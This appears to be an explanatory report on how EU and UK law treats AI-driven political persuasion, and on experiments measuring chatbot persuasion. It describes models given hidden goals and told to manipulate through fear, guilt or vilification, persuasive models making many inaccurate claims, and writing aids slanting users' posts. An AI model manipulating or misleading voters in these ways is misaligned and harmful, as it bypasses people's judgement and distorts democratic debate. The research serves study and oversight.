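The Commission mainly lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, with examples such as suicide, addiction, fraud and violence. The harm must also follow from what people do after the distortion, so the resident's distress at opening the message probably doesn't count. If she votes against the tram and it loses, people who would have ridden it are worse off, but those who would have paid for it may be better off. A regulator would therefore have to judge how the city should have voted in order to call the result a harm.

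A more promising argument is that the harm is to the democratic process. The AI Act names the protection of democracy among its aims, and it covers harm to a group of persons, which could be an electorate. The Commission accepts that broader harms to society may compound harms to individuals. It tells regulators to consider systemic and indirect effects, how many people are affected, whether many small actions add up, and whether the damage can be reversed. Covert manipulation that decides a national election would look serious by all of these criteria.

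But the guidelines mention harm to society only as an addition to other harms, and they require the effects on individuals to be material and significant in every case. None of their examples is an election won by persuasion. The two bans cover political persuasion most clearly when it leads to violence, as when a chatbot exploits migrants' discontent and pushes them towards violent extremism. A claim that a changed opinion is itself a significant harm would very likely fail. A claim of harm to an entire electorate would be arguable, but a court would have to read the ban more broadly than the Commission does.

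### Duties that stop short of a ban

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including, in point 8(b), systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. That point excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans canvassing routes. The anti-tram campaign's system would be high-risk. An ordinary chatbot that a campaign had repurposed to win votes would also be high-risk, because the Act treats anyone who gives an existing system a high-risk purpose as its provider.

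Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These product safety rules do not limit how many voters a system can talk to, and the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027. A chatbot falls outside point 8(b) if its maker does not intend it to influence votes, even if it influences them in practice.

Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This would rule out an AI agent built to pose as a worried neighbour. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The disclosure rule for text is much weaker, because it covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest and exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility.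 A party could have AI write a thousand different articles about the tram, have an editor check them, and publish them all without a label.

Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

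The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, through means such as persuasion and personalised targeting. This description fits what people fear from AI in politics, and it does not require the persuasion to be false or illegal. But each developer proposes its own threshold for acceptable risk, and the Code does not bind the campaigns that use the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

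### Paid political messages

The political advertising regulation, which has applied since 10 October 2025, deals with the anniversary message better than the AI Act does. It covers messages that political actors send or pay for, and other messages designed to influence a vote, in any medium. Political advertisements must carry a label that identifies the sponsor and the vote they concern.

The regulation also limits targeting. According to the Commission's summary, a campaign may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the people concerned and has their explicit consent. It may not profile people using sensitive data, such as their religion, ethnicity or political opinions, or target anyone at least a year below voting age. It must also explain how it targeted the advertisement, including any use of AI.

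The anti-tram campaign learned of a death from the resident's posts and never asked her permission to use it, so its message would very probably be unlawful. Nobody would have to decide whether the message was manipulative or prove that it harmed her. The regulation would not stop the campaign from sending the same photographs to every household in the city, because it restricts how the campaign chooses recipients, not whether it appeals to fear.

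How these rules apply to a conversation is less clear. If a campaign's agent writes to a voter, its message is political and would presumably need a label. But she may tell the agent about her rent, her health and her children during the chat. She would then have supplied the data herself, and a consent box at the start might be enough to let the agent tailor everything that follows. If she asks a general chatbot about the tram and no sponsor is involved, the answer is unlikely to count as advertising.

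Google announced in November 2024, and Meta in July 2025, that they would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation took effect. Both blamed legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. A law meant to make paid political messages more transparent has helped remove them from some of the largest advertising services in Europe. Campaigns can still post for free and use AI to write the posts or answer the comments. The withdrawal may have made these methods more attractive, though this is a guess.

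### Lawful content under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer than any other EU law to regulating lawful but harmful influence directly. It places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, their providers must look for systemic risks arising from the design or use of their services, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Lawful content can contribute to such risks, and providers must consider how their own systems recommend and amplify it.

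The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, an announcement of November 2026, shows how this works with lawful material. The Commission objects that TikTok's recommender draws people into "rabbit holes". As Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile* explains, the more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed shows. The Commission thinks that TikTok failed to assess this effect properly, and that pressing "not interested" may do too little because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want. The complaint is about the effect of repetition, so it doesn't depend on any video being illegal. But the finding is provisional and concerns mental health, where it is easier to agree on what counts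 as harm.

Politics is harder because a provider that promotes one party's lawful posts less to protect civic discourse may damage freedom of expression, which the DSA also lists for protection. The DSA does not define healthy civic discourse or specify how far a feed may favour one side before this becomes a risk. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, after concerns about Romania's presidential election. Its list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no fine against TikTok.

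### ChatGPT as a search engine

According to the same list, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, with 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It is the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that composes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because of the function it performs.

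The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the duties that follow from designation, which include assessing the service's effects on elections. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, compared ChatGPT's risks with those of services already under these duties and found similarly serious concerns about democratic integrity.

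It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million figure counts users of its search function, and that many conversations involve no search. Suppose a voter asks which party would do more about rents. If ChatGPT looks up the manifestos, the choice and ranking of sources clearly fall under the DSA. If it answers from what it learned in training, OpenAI could argue that no search took place, though the voter might not notice the difference. Vermeulen and Lemoine reply that providers must also assess "related systems", and that the chat function may be one.

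The Next Web reports a worry that some harms will fall outside both the AI Act and the DSA. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot, for example, may be too ordinary to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act and too loosely connected to search to come under the DSA. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that guidance under the AI Act focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights.

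Vermeulen and Lemoine note that, under the designation, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and OpenAI will have to publish a repository of the advertisements it carries. Jahangir reported on the plans for the designation in Tech Policy Press in October 2025, and Vermeulen told him that "bias tests" would not be enough to comply. But these duties apply to ChatGPT as a service. If a campaign rents a model from OpenAI and builds its own agent to email voters, the agent is a different service, and it would hardly reach 45 million users a month.

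### Is biased editing "still legal"?

AI sometimes influences political opinion even when nobody is campaigning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues found that language models that polish people's posts on contested topics can push the text towards one side. The team, which includes the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter, also examined EU law and concluded that the bias, "while problematic, is still legal".

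They base this conclusion on the AI Act and the DSA. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to document how they tested a model, but it is unclear whether they must test for a push in one direction. Point 8(b) of Annex III does not apply, because nobody offers a writing aid for the purpose of changing votes. The labelling rule for text will rarely bind a platform. Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that biased editing is a systemic risk under either law. Under the DSA, they say, somebody would first have to show that it affects rights, public debate or voting, and a biased edit need not be false or misleading as disinformation is. They expect weak enforcement in any case, citing a report that all the platforms had abandoned a commitment to help fund an independent body for researchers' access to data.

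This analysis describes the AI Act as not yet in force, but the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. The analysis does not discuss that ban, which the Commission reads as covering systems that manipulate without anyone intending it. Including the ban would probably not change the conclusion. A slight slant in a post that the user reads and approves falls far short of substantially impairing her judgement, and the ban's requirement of significant harm would remain an obstacle.

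Their doubt about systemic risk under the AI Act is more questionable. The Act's definition includes foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole if they arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. The passage that Tsirtsis and colleagues quote from the Act's preamble mentions "harmful bias" as well as false content, and the Code of Practice explicitly names manipulation. A developer could answer that the Code concerns strategic distortion and that an unplanned slant isn't strategic. Many writing aids also run on small models well below the threshold for these duties.

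Tsirtsis and colleagues seem most open to challenge on the DSA, which requires providers to assess "foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse. This duty applies without proof that damage has happened, and even when the content is true. The TikTok case suggests that the European Commission will apply it to the cumulative effect of lawful material. The Commission also investigates AI built into platforms. Its list shows that it opened an investigation of Grok, the chatbot on X, in January 2026. So X may already have to assess whether Grok slants its explanations of political posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues would still be right that no EU rule forbids the slant itself. If X assessed the risk honestly and took reasonable measures, some bias could lawfully remain.

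### Why Britain dropped "legal but harmful"

The United Kingdom left the EU before these laws existed, and it nearly adopted its own duty on lawful content. The Online Safety Bill that the government introduced in March 2022 would have made the largest platforms assess the risks to adults from kinds of legal but harmful material that ministers would list in secondary legislation. The platforms would also have had to state in their terms of service how they treated this material and follow those terms, but the bill did not require them to remove any of it.

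Opponents thought this would lead to censorship anyway. They argued that a platform that had to write a risk assessment about a category of speech would find it safer to remove the speech than to defend leaving it up, and that a future minister could add categories that suited the government. Supporters replied that platforms already removed lawful posts under their own rules, and that the bill would only make them open about it. In November 2022 Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge of the bill, dropped the duties for adults but kept those that protect children.

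The abandoned duties would have done little about political persuasion. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm to individuals, so it would have covered posts that encourage self-harm but not the manipulation of an election. The EU's ban on manipulative AI is also built around injury to a person, and neither definition of harm easily covers damage to public debate.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and the largest ones will also have to apply their own terms consistently. They must offer adults tools to see less of some material, such as posts that promote suicide or eating disorders, but the list does not include political manipulation. They must also take account of the importance of free political debate when they decide what to remove, which if anything protects persuasion. The Act made it a crime to send a false message if the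 sender knows it is false and intends it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. A knowingly false claim about the tram's cost would not meet that test if the sender only wants to win the vote.

The National Security Act 2023 contains a separate offence of foreign interference, which can cover covertly influencing British politics for a foreign power. Platforms have to treat such content as illegal. A British campaign that used the same methods with its own money would not commit this offence.

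Election law fills some of the gaps. It forbids making false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct to affect the result, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe them. In 2010 an election court removed Phil Woolas, a Labour MP, from his seat for making such statements. False claims about policies are generally lawful. The Advertising Standards Authority, which polices misleading advertisements for products, does not regulate advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters. Since 2023 much online campaign material has had to carry the name and address of whoever promotes it, but this rule does not require anyone to disclose that AI wrote it.

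Britain's strictest limit on otherwise lawful persuasion is its ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The ban is much older than generative AI and applies even to honest advertisements. When an animal rights group challenged the ban, the European Court of Human Rights upheld it in 2013 by nine votes to eight, in *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom*. The majority accepted that wealthy groups could otherwise buy an advantage in public debate, and that broadcasting was powerful enough to justify treating it differently from other media. Parliament has never extended the ban to the internet, so a group barred from advertising on television may still pay for an AI agent to talk to voters online all year, subject to spending limits at election time.

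## How far can an AI change political opinions in conversation?

In experiments since late 2024, chatbots have moved people's stated opinions by several points on a 100-point scale in about ten minutes, though most of the change disappears within months. They have also persuaded people more effectively than skilled humans in written conversation. Political scientists had reasons to expect that conversations would rarely change anyone's mind, because political advertisements usually have small effects.

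### How a persuasion experiment works

To test an AI on the tram vote, researchers would ask participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that the city should build the tram. They would then randomly assign each participant to either a conversation with an AI that argues for the tram or a control conversation about something unrelated, such as cooking. Afterwards, everyone would rate the statement again. If the first group's average was then 58 and the control group's was 49, the effect would be nine points.

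Researchers need a control group because ratings change even when nobody argues with the participants. Some people read the question more carefully the second time, and others answer carelessly. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so subtracting the control group's average final rating from the other group's estimates the effect of the argument. The first rating makes the estimate more precise because it lets researchers compare people who started from the same point.

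A percentage point here is one point on the scale of agreement, not one per cent of votes. An average shift of nine points could mean that everyone came to support the tram a little more, or that one person in ten went from 5 to 95 and nobody else moved. These would have different effects on a ballot but give the same average, so some studies also count how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale.

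### What made chatbots persuasive in 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. About 77,000 British adults from an online survey platform each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. The average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points.

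In the British study, conversation persuaded people more than reading did. GPT-4o moved them about three points further in a dialogue than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. In an earlier, smaller American project, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British result deserves more weight on dialogue because the study was larger, but the two projects' results on tailoring are broadly similar.

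Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring messages. Depending on the method, the model or its training used a participant's age, gender, party and ideology, as well as their own explanation of their views. Tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by no more than one point with any method. This is surprising because many people worry most about AI that adapts its message to each voter. The experiment didn't test what would happen if a campaign exploited something more intimate, such as the death of a brother. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile did persuade better.

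Larger models persuaded more, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in their initial training. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, apparently differed only in this later training, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive.

To make chatbots more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues also used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of openly available models by 2.3 points. One of them, small enough to run on a laptop, went from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with modest resources could therefore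 build a persuasive agent without a large AI company's permission.

The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on personal stories and sympathetic listening.

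### Voters and candidates

Policies are often easier to argue about than candidates, because many people have never thought much about policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in three national elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers instructed the chatbots to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the other person's views.

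After about six minutes of conversation, the chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. People moved less when a chatbot argued for the candidate they already supported. David Rand, a senior author of both the American and British studies, told Scientific American that the American shift was a couple of points and not a huge effect.

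Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. Americans had years to make up their minds about Trump, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody has tested this. The project also covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

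Of the two American chatbots, the one arguing for Trump was less accurate, according to a referee's report on an earlier draft of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) in the journal's peer review file. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when the models are instructed to be truthful. If a model has learned more reliable material for one side than for the other, two campaigns could tell it to be truthful in identical words and one would still spread more falsehoods.

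### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a campaign would do better with an AI than with good human staff, which the evidence above does not show. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three concerned ten British policy proposals. Participants typed to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and the typical conversation took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

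The researchers gave the human side many advantages. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a larger bonus for each conversation the better they did relative to the AI. The professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

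The table gives each group's effect in points relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
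| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI led on all ten proposals. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The most persuasive, a coached debater, scored four points below the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. Some of these participants would presumably have switched to support without hearing any argument, so the difference between the AI and human figures is more informative than either figure alone.

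The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see which of their own past conversations had worked. They could also ask what the AI would have written at any stage of an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. So the AI could change what people did with their own money as well as their survey answers, although the sums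 were tiny.

Text suits an AI better than it suits most people. A canvasser who is persuasive in person may be much less so in writing, and the experiments don't show whether an AI or a person would be more persuasive face to face or by telephone. They also don't cover persuasion among friends, who may trust each other more than their arguments justify.

### The AI at human speed

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and started to appear in less than a second. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that wrote at roughly the debaters' pace and length, averaging 55 words after a 92-second delay. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.7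 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

Participants exchanged as many turns with the slower AI as with the fast one, so the number of turns does not explain the fast AI's advantage. They rated the slower AI as more human, but they also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. These last two ratings fell by almost twice as much as those for enjoyment and feeling understood.

This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it writes and how fast, but weaker evidence about either one separately, because the experiment changed both together. The chat software may also have exaggerated the advantage a little, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. A real campaign's staff could do both. Developers and platforms would have to decide whether to slow AI down on purpose.

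### Counting claims

Longer replies contain more checkable claims, which are statements a fact-checker could look up, such as the cost of a mile of tramway. The fast AI made about 37 of them per conversation and the slow one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the 2026 study, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. After adjustment for the number of claims, there was no longer a detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AIs.

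The 2025 experiment had already found a similar pattern. Each additional claim went with an increase of about 0.3 points, and instructions or training that made a model more persuasive generally made it supply more claims. But neither study assigned the number of claims at random while holding everything else constant. Something that tends to accompany many claims, such as a more confident or better organised case, could explain part of the effect.

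Accuracy fell as models became more persuasive. In the 2025 study, an automated checker with web access, whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when the model was told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. Conversations under these conditions contained about 22 claims, nearly 30 per cent of which were inaccurate.

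The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

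Participants in the 2026 study were bad at noticing false claims. Their judgments of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Since people do so little to filter out errors, accuracy depends mainly on whoever builds and instructs the AI.

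### What is left after months

A month after the 2025 experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The referee for the voter study reports a similar figure, about a third. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everyone who had taken part in the 2026 study, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations.

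Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser about Save the Children showed no detectable difference when they received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. People who answer a survey months later may also differ from those who don't, but the AI's advantage remained after correcting for this.

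On this evidence, a single conversation has a small lasting effect on opinion. About 85 per cent of the initial effect had disappeared most of a year later, which counts against the claim that a chatbot can permanently convert voters in a quarter of an hour. The remaining two points suggest that the original change was genuine, since people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so for that long.

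But a campaign only needs people to hold an opinion when they vote, and their votes still count if the opinion fades afterwards. An agent that talks to people in the final week would lose much less of its effect before polling day than one that talks to them earlier. An agent could also come back every month. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, add to it, or just annoy people, and this matters more for lasting influence than the size of the effect after one chat.

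### What happens when an AI is told to manipulate

The experiments described so far measured persuasion of any kind. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation separately, using their company's model, Gemini 3 Pro. They too see manipulation as bypassing a person's judgement, but they count deception as a form of it. They think manipulation wrongs the person even when it fails, so they measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their minds.

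Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for police use of live facial recognition, and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group of participants read one-sided arguments on cards instead of talking to an AI.

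A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and vilifying an opposing group. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other model. These figures are rough because the checking model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent of the time on difficult ones, where human judges also disagreed with each other.

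Both versions of the AI changed more opinions about policy than the cards did. Of the 553 people who read cards arguing against their initial view, 174 (about 31 per cent) crossed the midpoint, compared with 232 of the 508 (about 46 per cent) who talked to the AI that had only a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues report that the odds of crossing were 1.83 times as high with this AI as with the cards, and 2.10 times as high with the AI that had manipulative instructions. People were also more willing to sign a petition after talking to either AI, but donations did not differ reliably.

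The gap between 1.83 and 2.10 was too small to distinguish from chance. More than three times as many replies contained a manipulative tactic, but there was no measurable gain in changed opinions about policy. A modest gain could still have escaped detection. In the other two subjects, manipulative instructions did help on some measures, making people more likely to commit further to an investment they already favoured and to switch to a different health supplement.

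People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it vilified a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the causes could run the other way, because a model may appeal to guilt only after somebody resists persuasion. The comparison with cards also mixes the effect of the arguments with the effect of having a conversation at all. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not do anybody serious harm, so they did not test what manipulation can do to a person in a crisis.

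### Is a flood of facts manipulation?

If manipulation bypasses judgement, then giving people evidence looks like the opposite. The AI that beat the debaters mostly gave reasons, to people who could answer back. It didn't depend on hiding its purpose, either. Participants in the voter study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and their views still moved. Disclosure may reduce persuasion when it reveals whose side the AI is on, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

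Whether the method respects people's judgement depends on why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Each claim might add a little weight, as evidence should. A long list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Neither seems manipulative if the claims are true. But people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. An AI that sends 300 words at a time would then be exploiting a mental shortcut, even if everything it said was accurate.

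People's failure to notice false claims fits the last explanation but doesn't prove it, because somebody can weigh a plausible but false figure about hospital waiting times sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, yet in the follow-up the AI's effect lasted at least as well as that of the human persuaders, who wrote less and gave their partners more time to think. This is some indirect evidence against that explanation, but a direct comparison of the same claims presented at different speeds would be more convincing.

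A campaign that instructs its AI agent to make as many factual claims as possible, knowing that a third of them may be wrong, isn't engaged in rational persuasion, which requires honest reasons. The campaign may not intend to deceive anyone in particular, but it is careless about the truth in a way that voters can't detect, and this is legal for most political subjects.

There is also a good case that this kind of persuasion can leave people better informed. Human campaigners are often selective or misleading too, so the AI should be compared with what people would otherwise have heard. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less so. Participants said they learned more from the AI than from human partners, which is a benefit if what they learned was true. In the experiment on perceived bias, ChatGPT argued against common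 misconceptions about economics, with instructions not to fabricate evidence. Small charities and local groups that could never afford canvassers might also be able to use AI to reach people.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two 2025 studies, political scientist Lisa Argyle adds that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A voter who talks to agents from both sides of the tram dispute may well learn more about trams than one who saw only posters. A voter who hears from a single well-funded agent that supplies thirty facts against the tram and none in favour would also know more than before, but she would be a worse judge of whether to build it.

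Better accuracy alone would not help a voter, because a campaign's AI agent would still give her only one side. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by almost five percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same. A campaign could therefore insist that its agent tell the truth without obviously losing votes.

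## Can AI shift opinion through ordinary writing help, summaries and answers?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told each chatbot which side to argue for. Most people use chatbots for more ordinary tasks, such as tidying a post, explaining a news story or finding the deadline to register to vote. They haven't asked for an argument, so they have less reason to be on guard.

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot what the city's tram would cost, and it gives a figure that is too high. This may be an error, taken from an old web page, and the next mistake may be too low. It may be unintended bias, if the chatbot regularly picks high estimates because opponents of trams wrote more of its training data. Or it may be deliberate steering, because the company told the chatbot to prefer high estimates or a campaign filled the web with pages for it to find. The resident sees the same figure in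 every case. Researchers can tell error from bias by asking many questions and checking whether the mistakes lean one way. They usually need evidence from inside the company or the campaign to prove steering.

### Edits that lean to one side

Tsirtsis and colleagues found the editing bias, which they judged to be legal in the EU, through their own experiments. They gave nine language models from five families posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models either to improve a post, for example by making it more polished or engaging, or to turn an argument into a post. They also gave every model a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

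Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human texts whose side was known. It correctly classified about 87 per cent of the human posts and 90 per cent of the arguments. The bias of an edit is its score minus the original's score. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded edits that scored on the opposite side from the original, since a user would be unlikely to share them.

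One of the models, a version of Google's Gemma 3, shifted posts on all six topics. It moved them in favour of abortion, feminism, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, though on a few topics their bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

The push favoured both Clinton and Trump, so it does not look partisan. Part of it may come from a tendency to make any text sound more positive, though the experiments did not test this. Such a tendency could still matter politically, because in a vote on a ballot measure, more positive wording could help the yes side. If writing tools made everyone's posts about the tram slightly more positive, the campaign for the tram would benefit without having done anything.

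Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write its own statement about each topic. More favourable statements tended to go with a more favourable bias in the model's edits, but the correlation was only moderate (0.41). The models wrote favourably about atheism, for example, yet edited other people's posts against it. A developer who checks only a model's stated opinions could therefore miss the bias in its edits.

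### Why writers accept the edits

A biased edit affects other people only if the writer publishes it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that writers are quite willing to do so. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's full paragraph, from bullet points or from only a rating of agreement. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

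Writers changed the AI's text only 23 per cent of the time, and most of their changes were small. In 63 per cent of cases they preferred the AI's text to their own paragraph. Convenience can't explain this, because they had already written their own. In about half of these cases they said the AI's version expressed their opinion better than theirs did.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On 100-point scales, they rated people who used AI as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, and their text as 23.4 points more informative. They also saw them as more hopeful, less angry and much better educated. The distortions were roughly half as large when the AI had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

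Tsirtsis and colleagues measured a shift towards one side of an issue, whereas this effect makes both sides sound more extreme. If supporters of the tram sound keener and opponents more hostile, the average view expressed in posts may not change even though the two groups look further apart than they are. Readers would then have a false picture of public opinion even if nobody had changed their mind.

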